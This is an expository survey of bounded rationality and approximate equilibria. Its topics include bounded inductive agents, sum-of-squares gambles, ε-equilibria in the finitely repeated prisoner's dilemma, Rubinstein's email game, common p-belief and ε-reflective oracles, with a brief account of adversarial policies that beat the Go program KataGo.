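A logical inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar test to an agent that faces a series of choices. For each choice, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1. Competing hypotheses, each an efficient program, recommend options and promise rewards.

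The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates can't exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by taking the actions it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from those tests falls further and further below the total the hypothesis predicted.

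Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a remote binary digit of π, worth 0 or 1, or a stated amount x. One hypothesis recommends taking x and promises a reward of x. That promise is always kept, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. If the digits are unpredictable, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2 also keeps its promises on average. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of x and 1/2, and the agent has to earn that much. It can do so only if it almost always takes the digit when x is below 1/2 and takes x when x is above 1/2.

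The agent can satisfy both conditions by running an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) in round n for the ith hypothesis. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but their allowances eventually add up to enough for another test.

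Unlike the results on logical induction, this construction has an explicit bound for any given number of rounds. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance. In the example above, its average overestimate is at most about 0.012 after a thousand rounds and 0.000024 after a million.

But the same allowance makes the agent slow to test new hypotheses. With no other income, the tenth hypothesis can bid 1 only after about 10⁴³ rounds. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) shortens this to about 2,600 rounds, but raises the bound on the average overestimate after a thousand rounds to about 0.10. A low average overestimate at a given time is therefore not evidence that the agent has tested the best hypotheses.

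The theory also covers choices that depend on a prediction of the agent. In one example from Oesterheld and colleagues, option A pays 1/2, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program picks A and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts would know its own choice and, whichever option that was, would prefer the other. The bounded agent avoids this contradiction because it learns only from rewards it receives. A hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of 1/2 never fails, so the agent comes to pick A almost every time. More generally, if an efficient program can always identify an option with a guaranteed payoff, the agent earns at least that much on average in the long run.

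This protection requires the agent to have more computing power than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could simulate the agent, recommend whatever the agent was about to reject, and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the agent needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses, but it can never cover every hypothesis with as much computing power as its own.

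### Sure losses that the agent can't recognise

*Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality* (Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues, 2017) redefines sure gains and sure losses for gambles whose payoffs are polynomials in unknown quantities. A fully rational agent accepts every gamble that can never lose and refuses every gamble that always loses. Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard in general, so the paper applies these requirements only when the agent can prove that a gamble never loses or always loses by writing the polynomial, or its negative, as a sum of squares. A computer can check for such a proof in polynomial time.

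For example, 4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴ equals (2x² + xy − 2y²)² + (y² + 2xy)², so a gamble with that payoff never loses and the agent must accept it. The relaxation changes nothing for polynomials that have one variable, have degree two, or have two variables and degree four, because David Hilbert proved in 1888 that every non-negative polynomial of these kinds is a sum of squares.

Beyond these cases, the agent's losses can be large. The polynomial x²y²(x² + y² − 1) + 1 is never negative but isn't a sum of squares. Its smallest value is 26/27, so a gamble with this payoff in dollars always earns at least 96 cents, yet the agent needn't accept it. The agent may instead take the other side and lose at least 96 cents whatever happens. If it does, it must also accept the same bet at any multiple of the stakes, so its sure loss has no limit. An opponent can find the minimum with a few lines of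 calculus, so someone with a different method of proof can exploit the agent without having more computing power.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go programs provide an empirical parallel. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, then one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where it played better than any human. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, without playing Go well themselves.

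The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help, so the attackers' advantage didn't depend on speed or on looking further ahead. Training KataGo against the attack didn't remove the underlying weakness.

A guarantee against one class of opponents also holds against any smaller class inside it. For example, prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit are also safe from every linear-time trader. But strong players are a different class from players who have practised against one particular program, and KataGo's results against strong players were a poor predictor of its results against players who had practised against it.

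MarketMaker also reads the traders' strategies before it sets each day's prices, so a trader who finds a weakness can't count on it being there tomorrow. In contrast, a Go program's strategy no longer changes once its training has finished, so an attacker can keep practising against it.

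## Games in which rationality is almost common knowledge

In a game, a player's best action depends on what she expects the other players to do, and therefore on how rational she thinks they are. Theorems about games usually assume that every player is exactly rational and that this is common knowledge. Very small departures from these assumptions can reverse the predicted outcome, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a fixed last round or a joint attack planned over unreliable email.

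### A known last round

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns a player more, by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector. If the players know that they will play exactly 200 rounds, they will both defect in the last one. Nothing they do in round 199 can change that, so they defect in round 199 too, and by the same reasoning, called backward induction, they defect in every earlier round. They each earn 1 per round when they could have earned 3 by cooperating.

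In 1986, Roy Radner studied players who ignore very small gains. Suppose both players are conditional cooperators, who cooperate until the other defects and then defect in every later round. A player who first defects in round k of n gains 2 in that round but then gets 1 instead of 3 in each of the remaining n − k rounds. Her best deviation is to defect only in the last round, which gains her an average of 2/n per round. In a game of 200 rounds, conditional cooperation is therefore an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01.

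Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, draw a stronger conclusion from Radner's equations. The best reply to an opponent who will defect from some round onward is to start defecting one round before he does. A player who instead waits for him to defect first loses 2 in the round when she could have exploited him and 1 in the round when he exploits her, an average loss of at most 3/n per round over n rounds. But if she defects too early, she loses 2 for every round she could have waited. A player who doesn't know when her opponent will stop cooperating therefore risks much more by stopping too early than by waiting too long. Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for pennies*, shows that a very small ε can also support full cooperation until very near the end in finitely repeated games with smooth payoffs.

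For a fixed number of rounds, however, a small enough ε brings back constant defection. If two non-random strategies lead to some cooperation, there is a last round in which someone cooperates. That player would gain at least 1 by defecting from then on, which averages to at least 1/n per round over n rounds. So in a game of 200 rounds, the players can cooperate throughout if ε is 0.01, but if ε is below 0.005, they can't cooperate at all unless they randomise. As with the button-pressing machine, the result depends on the order in which the limits are taken.

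Even a single round of the prisoner's dilemma can have an ε-equilibrium far from any exact one. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3.01 instead of 5, and the other payoffs stay the same. Defecting still always gives a higher payoff, so mutual defection is the only exact equilibrium. But mutual cooperation is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01, and it gives both players three times as much as mutual defection. An agent acting alone whose choices are nearly optimal must earn a nearly optimal payoff, but in a game, even the payoffs of an ε-equilibrium can be far from those of any exact equilibrium. Anderson's theorem still holds for this game, because if ε falls to 0.001, neither player can cooperate with a probability of more than about 0.001 in any ε-equilibrium.

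Averaging over 200 rounds also makes the gain from defecting in the last round look small, although in that round defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 3. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, compare two ways of measuring this gain when players discount future payoffs. Measured from the start of a long enough game, the gain is negligible. But if players evaluate each deviation when they could make it, the gain is not discounted, and the only equilibrium for any ε smaller than the gain is to defect in every round.

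Mailath and colleagues prove that non-random strategies pass this stricter test if and only if they form an exact equilibrium, after every possible history, of some game whose payoffs and discount factors are within ε/2 of the original's. Cooperation that passes only the looser test isn't an equilibrium of this kind in any game with nearly the same payoffs. Radner also considered players who average their payoffs over only the remaining rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds with ε = 0.01, such players could cooperate through round 801. After that, fewer than 200 rounds remain, so a gain of 2 averages more than 0.01 per round.

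### Rational players with a small doubt

In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) instead model players who take every gain, however small, but aren't certain about each other's options, motives or behaviour. In the best-known version of the model, a player thinks her opponent might be committed to tit for tat, which means copying the other player's previous move. The calculation is simpler if the committed type is a conditional cooperator, as in Radner's equilibrium.

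Suppose each player thinks there is a small probability δ that the other is committed in this way. Nobody has defected so far, and m rounds remain, including the current one. If a rational player defects now, she reveals that she isn't committed, and a committed opponent will defect in every later round. Both players will then defect in the last round whatever happens before it, so by backward induction they will defect in every round after this one. She gets 5 now at most and 1 in each of the other m − 1 rounds, for a total of at most m + 4.

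If she instead cooperates until her opponent defects, she gets 3m from a committed opponent. Against a rational opponent, she gets at worst 0 in one round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of m − 1. The probability that her opponent is committed is still at least δ, since cooperation so far can only have raised it. Her expected total is therefore at least m − 1 + δ(2m + 1), which is more than m + 4 whenever 2m + 1 is more than 5/δ.

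If δ is 1%, rational players cooperate whenever at least 250 rounds remain, whether the game has 300 rounds or a million. In a game of a million rounds, a δ of one in 100,000 is enough to guarantee cooperation for the first three quarters. These are worst-case bounds, so the players may cooperate for longer. Again, cooperation disappears if δ goes to zero while the number of rounds stays fixed.

Even players who are certain of each other's rationality can cooperate in equilibrium if they are slightly unsure how long the game will last. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. But the same departure also allows an equilibrium close to any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure on her own. We can therefore use theorems of this kind to explain why cooperation can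 be rational, but not to predict that players will cooperate.

### How people play

In the ten-round experiments that Friedman and Oprea review, most people with some practice cooperated at first. Cooperation began to break down around the fifth round and was rare after the eighth. Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it appeared to predict behaviour well. But Cooper and colleagues found that cooperation declined gradually and that some people still cooperated in the last round, which a rational player never does. In their view, neither reputation nor altruism fully explained their results.

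Friedman and Oprea had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time. Mutual cooperation paid 10 points per minute, and a player who cooperated while the other defected earned nothing. In one version, the players could switch at any time, and took about 0.6 seconds to react. In another, the minute was split into eight rounds. If a player cooperates until the other defects, the most she can lose is (x + y − 10)τ, where x is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, y is the payoff for mutual defection, and τ is the reaction time as a fraction of the game. Depending on the payoffs, this maximum loss was between 0.08 and 0.16 points with continuous play, and between 1 and 2 points with eight rounds.

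The table compares the predicted and observed median shares of the time that both players cooperated. The predictions come from one class of ε-equilibria.

| x | y | Continuous play: predicted / observed | Eight rounds: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0.967 / 0.931 | 0.588 / 0.750 |
| 18 | 4 | 0.958 / 0.890 | 0.470 / 0.500 |
| 14 | 8 | 0.901 / 0.905 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| 18 | 8 | 0.873 / 0.811 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

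Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of rounds in new sessions. People hardly cooperated with two or four rounds per minute, but with 60 they cooperated almost as much as in continuous play. The results fit the theory well, but the theory needed extra assumptions, including that players start by cooperating and that their stopping times are spread evenly over a certain range. The experiments support Radner's idea that people pass up small gains, but because constant defection is also an ε-equilibrium of these games, ε-equilibrium alone wouldn't have predicted how much people cooperated.

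### An attack planned by email

In Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989), both players are rational but their communication is slightly unreliable. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) presents it as a problem for two generals, who can each attack or stay home. If both attack an unprepared enemy, each gets 1. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a prepared enemy, loses 2. A general who stays home gets 0, so attacking an unprepared enemy is worthwhile only if the other general attacks with probability at least 2/3.

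There is a 10% chance that the enemy is prepared, and only Mara learns whether it is. If it is unprepared, her computer automatically emails Leo's, Leo's sends back a confirmation, hers confirms that confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one-in-a-million chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each general then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and decides whether to attack.

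If messages never got lost, a single email would make it common knowledge that the enemy was unprepared, and a joint attack would be an equilibrium. If each message has a one-in-a-million chance of being lost, the computers exchange about a million messages on average before one is lost, but neither general ever attacks.

Mara stays home if she knows that the enemy is prepared. If Leo has received nothing, he is more than 99.99% sure that the enemy is prepared, so he stays home too. If Mara's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either her message got lost, with probability q, or it arrived and Leo's confirmation got lost, with probability (1 − q)q. The probability that her message got lost is therefore q/(q + (1 − q)q) = 1/(2 − q), which is more than 1/2 however small q is. If her message got lost, Leo stays home, so she would lose at least about 0.5 on average by attacking,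 and she stays home as well.

The same calculation applies to Leo when his confirmation gets no reply. His confirmation more likely than not got lost, which would leave Mara in the position just described, so he stays home. The argument continues for any number of messages. Lost messages are extremely rare, but the exchange stops only when one is lost. A player who gets no reply knows that either their own last message or the reply to it was lost, and their own message is always slightly more likely to be the lost one.

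Morris and Shin point out that the generals could do very well if they followed orders. Mara would attack whenever the enemy was unprepared, and Leo would attack if he had received at least one message. When the enemy was unprepared, the joint attack would fail only one time in a million. The plan breaks down because Mara would rather stay home if she gets no confirmation, Leo has to allow for this, and Mara has to allow for Leo's response. According to Morris and Shin, the breakdown requires both that the generals have different objectives, since each would rather have the other attack alone, and that neither can commit to a plan before the messages go out.

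Guaranteed delivery doesn't solve the problem if the delivery time is uncertain. Suppose a single message from Mara arrives either at once or s seconds later, with equal probability, and the generals' clocks aren't synchronised. Each general gains 1 for each second of joint attack and loses 2 for each second of attacking alone. If Leo plans to attack y seconds after receiving the message, Mara wants to wait y + s seconds after sending it, when she can be sure he has started. If Mara plans to attack x seconds after sending it, Leo wants to wait x seconds after receiving it. No pair of waiting times satisfies both conditions, so neither general ever attacks.

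### Common p-belief

Mara and Leo can have a million levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge and still be far from common knowledge for the purposes of this game. In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a different approximation, called common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if each player gives it a probability of p or more, each also gives a probability of p or more to the claim that they all do so, and so on without end. Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, proves that this is equivalent to a condition that is easier to check. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief whenever a p-evident event that implies it has happened. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, extend the equivalence to players who can receive uncountably many different signals.

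In the email game, it is never common p-belief that the enemy is unprepared if p is 1/2 or more. Any set of outcomes in which the enemy is unprepared includes one with the fewest messages. In that outcome, the general still waiting for a message thinks it more likely than not that the exchange stopped one message earlier, in an outcome outside the set. That general gives the set a probability below 1/2, so the set can't be p-evident.

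Now suppose that Mara's computer sends one message and Leo's sends no confirmation. If the message arrives, Leo is certain that the enemy is unprepared, and Mara thinks there is a probability of 1 − q that he has received it. It is then common (1 − q)-belief that the enemy is unprepared. Mara will attack as long as 1 − q is at least 2/3, so a joint attack is still possible even if a third of messages get lost. With endless confirmations, it fails even at a loss rate of one in a million, because the extra messages give each general something new to wait for before attacking.

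Monderer and Samet proved that high common p-belief restores continuity in general. If a finite game has an equilibrium in which every player would lose by switching to another action, then for some p below 1, the players can keep to that equilibrium whenever the payoffs are common p-belief. In the generals' game p is 2/3, and they can attack exactly when it is common 2/3-belief that the enemy is unprepared. Whenever this condition holds, each general believes with a probability of at least 2/3 that it holds and hence that the other will attack, so attacking is a best reply. Both staying home is also an equilibrium, so the theorem shows only that they can attack.

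If the threshold is below 1/2, the communication system hardly matters. Suppose a general who stays home while the other attacks an unprepared enemy also loses 2. Attacking is then worthwhile if the other general is at least 40% likely to attack. Morris and Shin use another result by Kajii and Morris, which applies when both generals' beliefs come from the same initial probabilities. If an event has an initial probability of 1 − r and p is below 1/2, the event is common p-belief with a probability of at least 1 − r(1 − p)/(1 − 2p). When p is 40%, this lower bound is 1 − 3r. So if the enemy is prepared only 1% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which the generals attack together at least 97% of the time, however they communicate.

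High common p-belief may not be enough, though, when players choose from a continuous range. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, the two generals want to meet somewhere on a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather. Mara sees the weather, while Leo has a forecast that is wrong 1% of the time. Each general's payoff falls with the square of the distance between them, so each goes to the other's expected location. The distance between Mara's dry-weather and wet-weather locations is therefore 98% of the distance between Leo's dry-forecast and wet-forecast locations, which is in turn 98% of hers. This is possible only if both distances are zero, so in equilibrium the generals meet at the same place whatever the weather. The same is true for any error rate above zero.

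### Which beliefs count as close?

Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, show that perturbations similar to the one in Rubinstein's email game exist for a very large class of games. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of every action that isn't a best reply to any belief about the other players' remaining actions. Apt (2007), in *Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, proves that these are exactly the actions that players can choose when their rationality is common knowledge.

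By the structure theorem, for any rationalizable action in a finite model of a game, a player can have beliefs arbitrarily close to the original ones, up to any level we choose, that make that action the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one after further small changes in belief. Economists often use stricter rules, such as choosing the equilibrium that is best for everyone, to select one of several rationalizable outcomes. The theorem implies that none of these rules gives predictions robust to such small changes in belief beyond those that rationalizability already gives.

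Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this with two versions of the email game. A joint attack pays each general 0.4 and attacking alone costs 0.6, so a general should attack only if the other is at least 60% likely to join in. Half of all messages get lost, so a general whose message goes unanswered believes with probability 2/3 that it was lost. In one version, no messages go out when attacking never pays, and the usual induction makes everyone stay home. In the other, no messages go out when attacking pays whatever the other general does. Since 2/3 is more than 60%, the same induction now makes everyone attack. A general who has sent or received a thousand messages has the same first thousand levels of belief in both versions, but must stay home in the first and attack in the second.

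The proof assumes richness, meaning that for every action there are possible payoffs under which it is the best choice whatever the others do. In the version where everyone attacks, the state where attacking is always best satisfies this assumption for attacking, and the induction could not start without such a state. *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* calls the richness assumption an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings, because it gives up essentially all common knowledge about payoffs.

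Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, raise another objection for games with several moves. If every strategy is optimal under some possible payoffs, players can explain any move as rational, so assuming that an opponent is rational doesn't help predict her plans. If players instead disagree slightly about which payoffs are possible, predictions from backward induction still hold, but those that rely on reading earlier moves as signs of a player's intentions do not.

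*Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, by Weinstein and Yildiz, studies infinitely repeated games. It shows that for any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what she could guarantee herself, some small change in beliefs makes those payoffs the only rationalizable ones. This holds even if the players still believe that the payoffs of the repeated game are common knowledge. One small change in beliefs can therefore make cooperation the only possible outcome of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and another can do the same for defection.

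Such doubts have limited effects. Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris proved that in games with a single move, small errors in belief can't make an action rationalizable if it wasn't already. For example, a slight doubt about the payoffs doesn't make cooperation rational in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Small errors can only affect which outcome occurs among those that exact common knowledge had left open. The three also studied measures of distance under which players with similar beliefs must behave similarly. By such a measure, a general who has exchanged a million messages is still far from having common knowledge.

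Kajii and Morris require the perturbed game to be close to the original before anyone receives information. This rules out the version of the email game in which everyone attacks, because the state where attacking is always the better choice has an initial probability of 1/2. If the unusual state has to be unlikely from the start, a perturbation can still make staying home the only outcome, but it can't do the same for attacking.

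Noisy observations can have the same effect as the emails. In an example by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme that Weinstein and Yildiz discuss, a joint attack gives each general θ, attacking alone yields θ − 1, and staying home yields 0. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, the generals can either both attack or both stay home. But if each general sees θ with a little private noise, the only rationalizable choice is to attack when the observed value is above 1/2 and stay home when it is below, however small the noise. The threshold also depends on public information, and in a version by Morris and Shin with an informative public signal, it can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

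Learning from shared data can keep players' beliefs about each other within known limits. *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians* (Liang, 2020) gives the example of two governors facing an epidemic. Each can impose a strong lockdown at a cost of 1 or a weak one at a cost of β, the growth rate of the disease. A strong lockdown works only if both impose it; if only one does, that governor's cost is 1 + β. Both see the same daily case counts, whose logarithm grows by β a day, plus random noise. Liang assumes that both governors are certain that β lies in a confidence interval calculated from these data, that each is certain the other is certain of this, and so on.

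If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a 95% interval extends about 0.10 either side of the estimate after ten days and about 0.02 after thirty. A strong lockdown is rationalizable whenever the whole interval is above 1. If the true growth rate is 1.2, there is about a 97.5% chance that the interval meets this condition after ten days. Liang proves that confidence in such a prediction approaches certainty as data accumulate, provided that all the learning methods the players might use converge together. Otherwise, some method may still give a very different belief however much data there is, and the prediction can remain uncertain. In another of Liang's examples, players judge a good by ten attributes after seeing only 20 other goods, and they could almost always reasonably disagree about its value.

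### What a player loses by ignoring the error

The generals on the street lose very little if they ignore the possibility of a wrong forecast. Suppose Mara goes to the bar when it is dry and the restaurant when it is wet, and Leo follows his forecast. When it is dry, Mara's best reply is to stand 1% of the way from the bar to the restaurant, because Leo has a 1% chance of being at the restaurant. Going all the way to the bar raises her expected loss by only 0.0001, on a scale where being at opposite ends is a loss of 1. If the generals must play exact best replies, they have to ignore the weather entirely, but if they tolerate losses of 0.0001, they can meet at the right place 99% of the time. The discontinuity in this game therefore comes from requiring exact best replies.

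In the email game, whether a plan counts as an approximate equilibrium depends on when the generals measure their losses. Under the plan that works for generals who follow orders, Mara attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared and Leo attacks after receiving one message. Leo can't improve on this plan. Mara could gain only by staying home when no confirmation arrives, which is so rare that, before any messages go out, she expects to gain less than a millionth of a unit by doing so. The plan is therefore an ε-equilibrium at that point, for an ε of one in a million. But while Mara is still waiting for a confirmation, she would lose about half a unit by attacking, so she wouldn't attack even if she tolerated small losses.

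The structure theorem raises the same problem in a more extreme form. If half of all messages get lost, the chance of exchanging a thousand is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. If an actual email system had produced the generals' beliefs, nobody planning ahead would worry about the difference between the two versions. Weinstein and Yildiz respond that in many real situations there was no such system. People have beliefs about each other, and economists use the initial probabilities only to describe those beliefs. An outside observer who knows only the first few levels of these beliefs then has no grounds for dismissing either version as improbable.

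## Reflective oracles with a margin of error

The generals in the email game reason about each other's reasoning without end, but two programs that try to do this by simulating each other never finish. Suppose two programs play matching pennies, where each picks heads or tails, and the first wins a dollar if the choices match, while the second wins it if they differ. Each has the other's source code and unlimited computing time. If each simulates the other before choosing, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever makes a choice.

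A better prediction method wouldn't help, because no prediction is correct. If the first program is certain to pick heads and the second can predict this, the second picks tails. But the first would have predicted that and picked tails too. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) note in *Reflective Oracles* that even a device that can tell whether any ordinary program halts wouldn't solve the problem, because it can't in general predict programs that consult the device.

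### How a reflective oracle ends the regress

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can query the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above a given threshold p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability equals p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

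This freedom lets the oracle avoid the liar paradox. A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 more than half the time, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

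An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It uses a program that outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + g/2, where g is the expected payoff of action 1 minus that of action 0, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If so, action 1 is better. The program may contain other agents of the same kind, but each asks the oracle only one question, so nothing runs forever.

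In matching pennies, let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players pick heads. Heads wins for the first player with probability y and tails with probability 1 − y, so the first player in effect asks the oracle whether y is above 1/2. The second player in effect asks whether x is below 1/2. If y were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes to the first player, making x equal to 1. It would then have to answer no to the second, making y equal to 0, which is a contradiction. A y below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. So y must be 1/2, and the same reasoning gives x = 1/2, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

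Fallenstein and colleagues prove this in general. The oracle answers the agents' questions correctly if and only if their choices form a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one the agents play, but only if they all consult the same oracle. Suppose two drivers each want to keep to the same side of the road as the other. Under one reflective oracle, both keep left, and under another, both keep right. If each driver consults a different oracle, they crash, even though neither oracle has made an error.

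### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof is a fixed-point argument. It uses two infinite tables, one listing the probability that the oracle says yes to each question and the other listing the probability that each program outputs 1. A revision step produces new tables from old ones. The new probability of a yes is 1 if the listed probability for the program in the question is above the question's threshold, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal. To revise a program's entry, we follow the program for one step. If it flips a coin, its new entry is the average of the entries for the two states it could reach. If it consults the oracle, the average is weighted by the listed probabilities of yes and no. Any pair of tables that the revision step can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle.

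Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. It requires the space of tables to be compact and convex, the permitted revisions of each pair to form a non-empty, closed and convex set, and limits of permitted revisions to be permitted too. The oracle must be free to randomise at equality. If it had to give a definite yes or no, the only permitted answers would be 0 and 1, which don't form a convex set, and the liar program would have no consistent answer.

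For a finite set of questions, an ordinary game is enough to find the oracle's answers. Suppose there are n questions, and the program in each question consults the oracle at most B times and only about questions in the set. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. For example, ten questions with up to three consultations each require 70 players.

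### A margin around the threshold

An oracle is ε-reflective if it answers yes when the program's probability is above p + ε and no when it is below p − ε. Otherwise it may answer in any way, so it can make mistakes close to the threshold p. This definition and the calculations that follow from it are new to this report, but the agents and their questions are those of Fallenstein and colleagues.

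An agent with two actions asks the oracle whether a program returns 1 with probability above 1/2. That probability is 1/2 + g/2, where g is the first action's expected payoff minus the second's. If g is more than 2ε, the probability is above 1/2 + ε, so the oracle must say yes and the agent takes the first action. If g is below −2ε, the oracle must say no and the agent takes the second. No agent takes an action that is more than 2ε worse than its best one, so the agents play a 2ε-equilibrium in the strict, well-supported sense. Conversely, any play that meets this condition is consistent with some ε-reflective oracle. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, each agent can lose at most 0.02.

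The most an agent can lose to the oracle's error grows with the number of actions. Fallenstein and colleagues suggest comparing the first two actions, then the winner with the third, and so on. If the margin of error is ε, each comparison can lose up to 2ε, so choosing among k actions can lose up to 2ε(k − 1). With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.0001, that is about 0.2. A knockout tournament among the same actions takes only ten rounds, so it loses at most 0.002.

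In matching pennies, a margin of 0.01 keeps both players' chances of heads between 49% and 51%, close to the exact equilibrium. But in a prisoner's dilemma where defecting gains almost nothing, a small margin permits full cooperation, which is far from any exact equilibrium.

The oracle's answers can also be made continuous by having the probability of a yes rise linearly from 0 at p − ε to 1 at p + ε. If the program's probability changes by δ, the probability of a yes then changes by at most δ/(2ε). With ε at 0.01, a change of 0.001 shifts the probability of a yes by at most five percentage points, whereas an exact oracle could switch from a certain no to a certain yes. Each revision now has only one possible result, so Brouwer's simpler fixed-point theorem is enough for a finite set of questions like the one above. An agent with two actions picks the worse one with probability 1/2 − |g|/(4ε)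 when |g| is below 2ε, so its average loss is at most ε/4.

However, continuous answers don't make the players' behaviour continuous in the payoffs. In the earlier game, each general gets θ from a joint attack and θ − 1 from attacking alone. With an exact oracle, both can stay home for any θ up to 1. With the smoothed oracle and a margin of 0.01, behaviour still jumps, but at θ = 0.98. Both can stay home until θ reaches that value, and just above it the only consistent outcome is that both attack.

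The post *finding reflective oracle distributions using a kakutani map* considers exact oracles whose answers to different players may be correlated. It shows that the set of equilibria is then a Kakutani map of the game's parameters, which is close to being continuous. If the parameters converge and the equilibria converge with them, the limit of the equilibria is an equilibrium of the limiting game. But equilibria can still vanish abruptly, as staying home does here.

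A margin of error also doesn't make the answers easy to find. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) shows that computing well-supported equilibria is PPAD-hard even with a fairly large constant error, in games where each player has two actions and plays separate two-player games with several others. Most researchers take PPAD-hardness to rule out a fast general method. Since ε-reflective answers for two-action games amount to well-supported 2ε-equilibria, finding them is equally hard.

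### Computable only in the limit

No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers to all questions. Suppose a program could calculate the oracle's probability of answering yes to any question, with an error of at most 1/3. We could then write a program T that does this calculation for the question "does T output 1 with probability above 1/2?" and outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T uses no randomness, so the oracle has to answer this question correctly and with certainty. The calculation is then accurate enough to determine the oracle's answer, and T does the opposite, which contradicts the answer being correct.

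The argument also rules out a computable ε-reflective oracle for any ε below 1/2, because T's output probability is 0 or 1, always 1/2 away from the threshold. This extension is also new. So although the result about equilibria degrades smoothly with the margin of error, a margin below 1/2 doesn't make the oracle computable.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit. This means a program can revise its guesses forever so that its guess for each question converges to the oracle's answer. Reflective oracles therefore can't be used to decide which programs halt.

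The program works through partial oracles. At stage k, a partial oracle covers the first k questions on a fixed list and gives each a probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It approximates a full oracle if each of its answers is within 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ of the full oracle's, which is half the gap between neighboring multiples. At stage 10, the error is at most 0.0005. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends this construction to agents with any finite number of actions.

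To test a partial oracle on k questions, the search runs the program in each question for k steps. When a program consults the partial oracle, the search slightly lowers the probability of each answer and assigns the leftover probability to the program stopping without output. If the partial oracle approximates a reflective one, the calculated output probabilities are therefore never too high. So if one is above the threshold, the true probability is too, and the partial oracle must answer yes.

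If a partial oracle passes, the search looks for one at stage k + 1 that also passes and changes no earlier answer by more than 2^−(k+1). If there is none, the search backtracks. Rounding an exact reflective oracle to each grid gives an infinite chain of partial oracles that pass, and each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the search backtracks to each stage only finitely often. Still, a stage with ten questions and 1,025 possible answers to each has about 10³⁰ candidates.

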